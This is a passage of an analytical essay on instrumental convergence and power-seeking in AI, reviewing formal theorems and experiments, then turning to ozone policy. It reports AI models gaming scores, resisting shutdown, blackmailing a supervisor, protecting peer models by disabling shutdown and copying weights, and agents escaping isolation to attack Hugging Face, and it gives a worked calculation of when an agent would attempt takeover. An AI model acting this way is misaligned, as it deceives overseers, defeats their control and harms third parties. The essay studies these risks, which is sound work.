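- The *pursuit claim*: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means.
- The *disempowerment claim*: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The usefulness claim is the easiest to support, because it depends only on how means and ends connect. But as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, it still requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom's wording suggests that a means promotes a goal by making it more probable, but philosophers have other accounts, and the argument has to work on at least one of them.

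The pursuit claim is harder to establish because agents usually have several goals, and may refuse to do what it takes to get something very useful when that conflicts with another goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

The disempowerment claim also depends on how much power an AI system would seek. Most people pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. An attempt would probably fail, but Thorstad thinks that most people also find world domination unappealing. Evidence that an AI system seeks some resources therefore doesn't prove the disempowerment claim.

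People often argue informally for the disempowerment claim by saying that developers will build *misaligned* systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that this category is too broad, because a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. The argument works only if developers build a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or one that values some other goal so much that achieving it outweighs that harm. Russell imagined such a case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can run trials.

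Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing won't take instructions as literally as Russell's imaginary system. This is a fair objection to the oldest examples, which assume that somebody has to write the goal as a formula. But a reply in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a long task. Experiments that give models such tasks are a better test.

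### Turner's model

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) set out the best-known formal argument. They use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that moves among a finite number of *states*. The agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state, which the agent receives whenever it is there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the *discount rate* γ, which is between 0 and 1. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

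The example has a starting state and three possible first moves. One shuts the agent down permanently. Another leads to a room on the left with two places, but the agent can stay put in only one of them. It can return to the other only by leaving and coming back each time. The third move leads to a room on the right with two places, and the agent can stay in either.

They define the power of a state s as

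POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

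Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A shut-down agent gets the shutdown state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two places, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent averages 7/12, because if it prefers the place where it cannot stay, it can be there only half the time. So the right-hand room gives the most power and shutdown the least.

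Power in this sense is the ability to do well at a goal picked at random. It involves rivals, weapons or money only if the states include them.

### Counting the reward functions

These averages depend on how likely each reward function is. If the agent's only goal were to shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on such choices, so they counted *permutations*. A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same rewards to different states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the claim as violate it.

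A simplified version of the example omits the left-hand place where the agent cannot stay, leaving four places where it can settle: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. These places have the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent is so patient that only its final place matters. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 put the highest reward at shutdown, 6 put it on the left and 12 put it on the right. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24, or three-quarters.

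The proof swaps rewards, so it needs no list. If shutdown is best under some assignment of rewards, swapping its reward with that of one of the right-hand places makes going right best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour going right as favour shutdown. The proof requires only that the right-hand room, like shutdown, offers a place to stay for ever.

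The 2021 proofs guarantee a share of at least half. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised that to three-quarters for a toy environment and found that the tendency strengthens as an environment offers more such swaps. In the count above, with k places to settle besides shutdown, the share of orders that favour shutdown is 1/(k + 1). The video game Pac-Man has many other places to end up, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

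Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown applies to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future in a finite, fully observable world. It also assumes that agents follow optimal policies, which they note trained systems rarely do. They state that they have not proved superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed some of these assumptions by studying a range of decision-makers, including some that choose at random and some that learn from experience.

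A move that leads to more power can even be less likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, moving north leads to a position with three possible end states and a power of 3/4, while moving north-east leads to a position with only two of those end states and a power of 2/3. The move north-east is twice as likely to be optimal because it is the direct route for any agent whose goal is one of those two.

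Their definition can also credit an agent with power it could never use. For any given person, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win the lottery. In another of their examples, a room leads to more end states than its neighbour, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. An agent that will never find those two actions can reach more end states from the neighbouring room, although the original definition ranks that room lower. They offer a modified definition that counts only policies the agent knows about.

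### Does the theorem prove the right thing?

Thorstad raises three objections to using this theorem as an argument for catastrophe. One is that the case for catastrophe needs the disempowerment claim, but the theorem Turner and colleagues prove is mainly about avoiding shutdown. He thinks shutdown avoidance gives no reason to expect a system to try to disempower humans, but matters at a later stage of the argument, as a reply to people who say that humans could simply switch off a system that was trying to do so.

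He is right about the disempowerment claim. The paper's claim that keeping options open leads to taking resources "to the detriment of any other agents" is a conjecture, and the paper says it is not yet formally understood when power-seeking disempowers others. An agent can also seek power, in the paper's sense, for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

But he limits the claim about shutdown avoidance to agents whose goals would disempower humanity, while the theorem covers agents with any goals. A delivery-scheduling system that makes small errors and resists correction would already be a problem for its owners and for any law that relies on an off switch. That harm is far short of a catastrophe, but it doesn't require the system to start out wanting power over people.

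### The Dreamland redesign

Thorstad also objects that a simple redesign seems to remove the threat. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the rooms offer, and the theorem now favours going there.

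The toy count reverses if the three places in the two rooms stay the same but shutdown is replaced with nine Dreamland states in which the agent can settle. With twelve different rewards in random order, the best one is in Dreamland 9 times out of 12. The agent therefore does best in a harmless equivalent of shutdown in three-quarters of the orders, the same share in which it previously did best by avoiding shutdown.

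Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remedy. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another and would value all those states alike. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the state-counting method on which the original result depended.

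A defender could reasonably reply that only differences that goals are likely to be about should count. Most tasks that people give an AI system concern the outside world, which has far more relevant variety than Dreamland, so leaving it would still sacrifice a lot. A developer would also have little use for a system that went to Dreamland, and would probably train it to stay and work. Both points seem right, but they rely on information about the goals of real systems, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none. The objection therefore defeats the bare count but not a version that includes a premise about the goals of AI systems.

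Dreamland also doesn't show that remedies are easy in practice. The more obvious fix is to penalize power-seeking whenever it appears. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that training with such penalties might instead teach a system to seek power discreetly, or in situations that nobody monitors closely, because power often leads to results that earn rewards.

### Permuted goals and trained agents

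Thorstad's remaining objection, the most serious, is that the theorem concerns rearrangements of an agent's goals, while an agent acts on the goals it has. He gives an example in which an agent values shutdown at 3, both places in the left-hand room at 2, both on the right at 1, and the other three states at 0. Those eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average, shutdown is strictly the best choice in 321 of them, about 19%. But the agent in his example has the original arrangement, so it chooses shutdown every time.

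Thorstad doubts that an agent with such goals was lucky and that slightly different training would have rearranged them, which is perhaps the idea behind the argument. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but he doesn't think he narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime without making him more likely to commit one.

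Turner and colleagues anticipated much of this. They write that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the counting argument does not establish how hard it is to design such a reward function.

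Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But under the orthogonality thesis, which separates understanding from motivation, an agent could reach that conclusion and not be motivated to act on it. To be reassuring, Thorstad needs evidence that training makes systems care about what they understand, while his opponents need evidence that it often fails to, and the count of permutations provides no evidence for either claim.

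### Gallow's mixed findings

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses standard decision theory to ask which choices a superintelligent agent, Sia, would tend to make if her desires were chosen at random. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later.

This concedes quite a lot, since preserving one's desires is on Bostrom's list and keeping options open is close to what Turner's theorem describes. But Gallow does not find that power-seeking in general is convergent. On Thorstad's account of the argument, disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also be biased towards preserving an option without being biased towards making it as secure as possible.

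The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow explained that an action leading to more later choices appears in more of Sia's possible plans, which favours it, but is also less predictable, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which bias would win in that case. He added that his assumptions about rationality were standard, and that critics would do better to question how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires. The leading sceptical analysis therefore has the same weak point as Turner's model, the basis of the leading power-seeking theorem.

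Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. The usual argument is that a system built to make paperclips would make fewer of them if somebody changed its goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal is not in itself irrational, because once the goal is gone, the agent no longer wants what it has stopped pursuing. Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal seems to depend on when it judges the change. If it compares possible futures before the change, using its present goal, the future in which it keeps that goal usually comes out better.

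### Tarsney's reply

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, aims to defend what is right in the instrumental convergence thesis. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each available plan yields a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

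Tarsney assumes that agents *maximize expected utility*, which he calls a substantive assumption. Such an agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the plan with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The usual defence of this assumption is that agents who violate it expose themselves to sure losses, which training would gradually eliminate. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. Tarsney is sceptical of this defence, and it is not obvious that AI systems fit the model. Turner's agents, which maximize total reward, rest on a similar assumption.

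Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a *random agent*. Every outcome has the same chance of getting a high utility, and the agent could have any set of preferences except indifference between all outcomes. He then compares four definitions of "more power". In each case, the agent chooses between option A, which offers more power by that definition, and option B.

| What A offers compared with B | What a random agent does |
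|---|---|
| Every lottery in B, plus others | More likely to choose A than B |
| Every lottery in B, with room to improve in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, plus others | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, with room to improve in every direction | More likely to choose A than B |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, which a surviving agent could usually get by doing nothing. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come closest to the second row, since they help with almost any goal, though Tarsney admits that this idealizes them. An agent that would gain this kind of power will also accept a small enough risk to get it.

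Gallow warns that the thesis becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney grants that his first two results are mathematically elementary, but thinks the bigger problem is that they rarely apply. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option offers every possibility that the other does.

### Why power cannot rank every choice

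Tarsney proves that no measure of power can score every situation so that random agents tend towards higher scores, unless we know something about the agents' goals.

His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option, which could be called the shield, lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and gives the other three a 1/3 chance each. The other, the spear, lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

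An agent that is easy to please finds three of the outcomes perfect, with a utility of 1, and one worthless. It prefers the shield, which lets it eliminate the worthless outcome and guarantee a utility of 1, while the spear gives it an expected utility of only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please finds one outcome perfect and three worthless. It prefers the spear, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2, while the shield gives it only 1/3.

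Most random agents will take the shield if most are easy to please, and the spear if most are hard to please. We cannot tell which kind is more common if we know nothing about their goals. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the process that produced the agent's goals, which for an AI system is its training.

### When great power is within reach

The problem shrinks as the available power grows. *Absolute power*, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is at least as good as anything else for every agent that maximizes expected utility, including those that are easy to please, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So the thesis predicts more about a system with a good chance of dominating everyone else than about one with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may require giving up other things the agent values,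 as a powerful person gives up a quiet private life.

Whether an agent should try to take control depends on its chance of success and on how well it would do by cooperating with people. Let its best outcome have a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. Suppose it expects 0.6 if it cooperates, about 1 if it tries to take control and succeeds, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 60%. That threshold rises to 95% if cooperation would give it 0.95, and falls to 20% if cooperation would give it only 0.2. Greater capability raises the agent's chance of success, and a better deal under cooperation raises the chance it needs.

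Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who think the risk is serious, accept a critic's points that AI systems may not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction and that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. But they suggest that people may constantly replace future systems, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, which would leave those systems with less to lose. The critic also pointed out that countries have conflicting goals without destroying one another. The philosophers reply that deterrence between countries requires roughly comparable strength, which would be missing between humans and a vastly more powerful AI. Convergence is one of several considerations for them, so it is enough if it lowers the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

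One agent can have power over outcomes without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others. Because an agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power, no definition of power could guarantee that it would seek it. But he suspects that when we don't know an agent's goals, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so the general tendency to seek power might remain.

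### The strongest version the proofs support

Together, the results establish a conditional claim. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility and nothing known about its goals favours one outcome over another. If one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the advantage extends in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and accept some loss or risk to do so. Staying switched on and acquiring free information are usually options of this kind. When nearly absolute power is within reach, the same reasoning applies to many more choices.

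This establishes the usefulness claim for survival and, with some idealization, for general resources. It supports the pursuit claim for agents that fit the assumptions. The disempowerment claim needs at least two further premises: that training gives some powerful systems goals that conflict with human control, and that those systems care too little about people to hold back. The orthogonality thesis implies that both are possible. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Tarsney claims to show how often training would make them true, and their proofs hold however often it does.

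## What trained AI systems have shown so far

The proofs about instrumental convergence concern idealized agents, so researchers need experiments to find out whether trained systems behave the same way. Since 2025, they have tested *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, for signs of self-preservation, and both sides cite the results. Older and firmer evidence supports another general principle, *proxy gaming* (also called reward hacking), in which a system scores well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure's designers wanted it to capture.

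### Proxy gaming

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a school pays teachers by exam results, the results will go up, partly from better teaching and partly from coaching for the exam.

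Machine learning is especially prone to this because training is a search for whatever scores well. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the strategies open to a system is an exploit, which earns full marks without doing the work. A system that tries ten strategies at random has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit. One that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and training will then strengthen it. Better search therefore makes gaming more likely, unless designers improve the scoring just as fast. (Where no exploit exists, as in a chess game with properly enforced rules, more search only produces better play.)

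The early examples come from video games. In 2013 Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

Neither program had any information about what its designers wanted. Modern language models can usually explain the purpose of a task well, but they still game the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it did so in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring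 program there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that text shows that the gaming is deliberate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of the episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. The article also counts 44 incidents in which AI agents, models that act through software tools, exceeded their task or deceived their operators. METR (2026) took these incidents from published reports, private disclosures by companies and its own tests, so they are not a random sample.

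Gaming can also spoil the measurements that other arguments about AI depend on. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
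|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and thinks that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Proxy gaming has appeared in very different systems over more than a decade, which supports treating it as a general principle. But one model's rate of gaming ranged from under 1% to 100% depending on the task. From this principle, a regulator can expect gaming wherever it is easy and goes unpunished, but cannot predict how often it will happen or how much harm it will do.

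### Resistance to shutdown

The most thorough test of shutdown resistance, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

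The researchers then varied the instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work, and 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the whole study included more than 100,000 trials and that resistance peaked at 97%.

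Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models resisted shutdown only because it was unclear which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that when the team told three leading models how to comply, by running the command again, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. In another control, the shutdown request came only after the model had finished its problems, and all three models complied every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

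These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay on only until it has delivered the coffee. Resisting shutdown during a task but not afterwards is roughly what the principle predicts, and one of the Palisade researchers agrees that the behaviour came largely from a push to complete the task. The follow-up does undermine the idea that this push outweighs a clear instruction.

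People disagree about how reassuring that is. Some argue that if a plain instruction can override this tendency, developers could attach similar limits to any goal, and the remaining danger would be accidents caused by unclear instructions. Others argue that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance, so a rule about shutdown wouldn't prevent the others. The experiments can't settle this, because they used short tasks with a single obvious shortcut.

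Thorstad adds that no serious harm was at stake in Palisade's test, that it covered only one task, and that most of the resistance after the first instruction came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance. This seems a fair point about a general principle, but a law about shutdown would still have to cover the least compliant model on the market.

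A model only produces text, and *The Law of Stop* notes that resistance takes effect only when a program executes that text. The models Palisade tested could interfere with the shutdown script because the test environment ran the commands they wrote. A switch outside that environment would have worked regardless of what the models wrote.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model could learn from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Several leading models blackmailed him over the affair in 79% to 96% of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. In a deliberately extreme variant, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an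 executive's life.

In a control condition, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that the replacement would have the same goals as they did. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain as purely instrumental behavior, because the replacement would have carried on the same work. Some models wrote that they did not trust the description of the replacement, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical.

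Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. Tests may therefore understate misbehaviour, at least in models that notice them. But the researchers did not control whether the model concluded it was being tested, and it may have been less likely to mention a test in runs where it was already going to choose blackmail.

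Anthropic's later *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) attributes the behaviour largely to a tendency learned in pretraining on human text, which later training did not do enough to suppress. Most of the safety training for those models consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools that the test provided. Human writing contains plenty of blackmail and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. A model could reproduce that pattern without working out that survival serves its goals.

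The remedies fit this explanation. In one experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wanted Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3%. Training on examples in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma was equally effective with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

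Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Training can therefore change this behaviour a great deal, but the later models' zero rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic withheld full results from a wider set of such tests on Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested, according to the document published with the model and quoted by software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved in unfamiliar ones more often than later models did.

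### The comparison with talking apes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, think that much of this work repeats an old mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, systematically and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's longest sentence, 16 signs begging for an orange, is also an example of proxy gaming.

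Summerfield and colleagues criticize the AI studies for relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in terms that suggest human motives. In a widely discussed chess study, for instance, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. They accept this as hacking, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad moves.

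They also object to the stories used to frame the tests. They argue that a model told both to finish a task and to shut down has to disobey one of the instructions. It might waver in the same way if a researcher told it to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better, which nobody would consider dangerous. They point out that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. They add that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed any wish to hurt people.

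This is a good argument against reading motives into the results, but it is less reassuring about what the systems might do. A model that is only playing a role could still do real damage if it had access to a company's actual email. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

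### Experiments with better controls

Some later studies make the missing comparisons. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately varied an explicit long-term goal and pressure to perform. Four models schemed in 74% to 81% of runs with the goal, compared with 22% to 32% in a condition without it. The models, which included o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were not new, but the result fits the theory well because they used covert means mostly when they had a goal to pursue. It also suggests that these models had few strong goals of their own.

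*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that separates self-interest from ordinary caution. A model sees performance data for an old system and a possible replacement, and decides whether the improvement justifies switching. It decides once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. If it rejects the switch both times, it may just have judged the improvement too small. If it rejects the switch only as the old system, the role must explain the difference, because the data were identical. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases that show this pattern. The reverse pattern is extremely rare, which suggests that the bias is more than random error.

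Other findings fit instrumental convergence poorly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models that had learned about their past dealings with another AI system. Without being told to protect that system, the models inflated its test scores, disabled its shutdown and copied its parameters to another server, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. Protecting the other system does nothing for the assigned task. Researchers who repeated the experiment on several models confirmed the general pattern but found that the models protected human employees from dismissal about as much. That looks more like loyalty learned from human writing than a strategy for gaining power.

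*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from a simulated AI laboratory, where models had ethical objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, though many models intervened openly. Gemini secretly interfered at similar rates in runs where it wrote that it might be in a test (7 of 12) and runs where it did not (4 of 8). Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures, so their rates cannot be used to rank the models or predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

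### The Hugging Face incident

An incident that no researcher had staged occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

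Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Many of the agents involved had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly inferred that the scorer would check those records. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

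The incident is about as direct as evidence of proxy gaming gets. The agents had no honest way to earn the score, and they put great effort into getting it anyway. The incident is also a partial answer to the complaint about contrived scenarios, since nobody designed the test to tempt models into attacking an outside company.

The findings support instrumental convergence, but more narrowly. Information, allies and access to other computers help with many goals, and the agents pursued all of these without being told to. This fits Tarsney's argument that free information is useful to almost any agent, except that the agents got their information at someone else's expense. However, they were pursuing a test score, and METR's findings do not show them seeking lasting control. The 700 participants were also copies of a few models and in contact with one another, so they provide far fewer than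 700 independent confirmations.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is puzzling if each was simply maximizing its own score. Part of the explanation may be that some had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information became useful for doing so. This explanation is simpler, but it also more or less describes instrumental convergence.

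### Results that would count against each principle

The principle that AI systems game proxies would be in doubt if models did so less as they became more capable, on tasks where scoring was imperfect and cheating was easier than honest work. The decline would have to extend to tasks unlike those used in safety training, and people would have to check the successful runs by hand. A decline due only to better scoring programs would not count, because such programs remove the opportunity to cheat without testing whether models still tend to do it.

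Such a test needs many runs. If a model cheats in none of 300 runs, its true rate could still be about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which is higher than o3's average on METR's broad task set. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without cheating. A model with a low average rate can also still cheat every time on one kind of task.

Instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems will pursue survival and resources more often when these would help with a goal than when they would not. If models resisted shutdown just as often after finishing a task as before, their resistance would have some other cause, such as imitation. If systems became very good at long, open-ended tasks while ignoring useful resources and access that they had no permission to take, the claim that they pursue such things would look wrong. Neither result would count against the separate claim that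 survival and resources are useful. No experiment so far has tested whether a system would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret when models can recognize a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI could detect it, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. This is reasonable, because training might teach a model to avoid detection. But if researchers treat bad behaviour as confirming the danger and good behaviour as a sign of concealment, no result can count against the claim that models are dangerous, and critics already call that claim unfalsifiable. To avoid this problem, researchers need a way to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks they cannot do this with ordinary tests before release and would need deep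 access to the developer's internal systems.

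## Earlier policies that rested on a principle before detailed forecasts existed

Governments have sometimes acted on general principles long before anyone could forecast the harm in detail. Advocates of precaution often cite ozone depletion and greenhouse warming, where the principle turned out to be right. Two other cases from the same decades support their argument less. Biologists accepted strict rules on genetic engineering to prevent a harm that never appeared, and several governments acted on a principle about population growth that proved wrong, and did terrible harm to the people they sterilized.

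### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers then put in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so unreactive that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them quickly. They last for 40 to 150 years, drift up into the stratosphere and break apart in ultraviolet light, which frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

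Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom that the first one used, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could measure these reactions in a laboratory, but total ozone loss was much harder to calculate because it also depended on how air mixes at high altitude and on reactions that nobody had studied.

Estimates of eventual ozone loss changed repeatedly between 1976 and 1984. According to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1976 that CFC releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy between 2% and 20% of the ozone, with a best estimate of about 7%. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that an Academy panel had raised its figure to 16.5%. The Academy lowered it to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, according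 to a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, adds that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase.

No one had observed an ozone loss either. Past CFC releases should have removed about 0.5% of the ozone by 1976, but natural fluctuations of up to 5% either way would have hidden the loss. The Academy advised that the government could safely wait two years for better measurements. It calculated that halving emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by at most one-sixth of 1%. Within a month, federal agencies began announcing plans for a phase-out anyway. Writing the rules took most of the two years, and manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays in October 1978.

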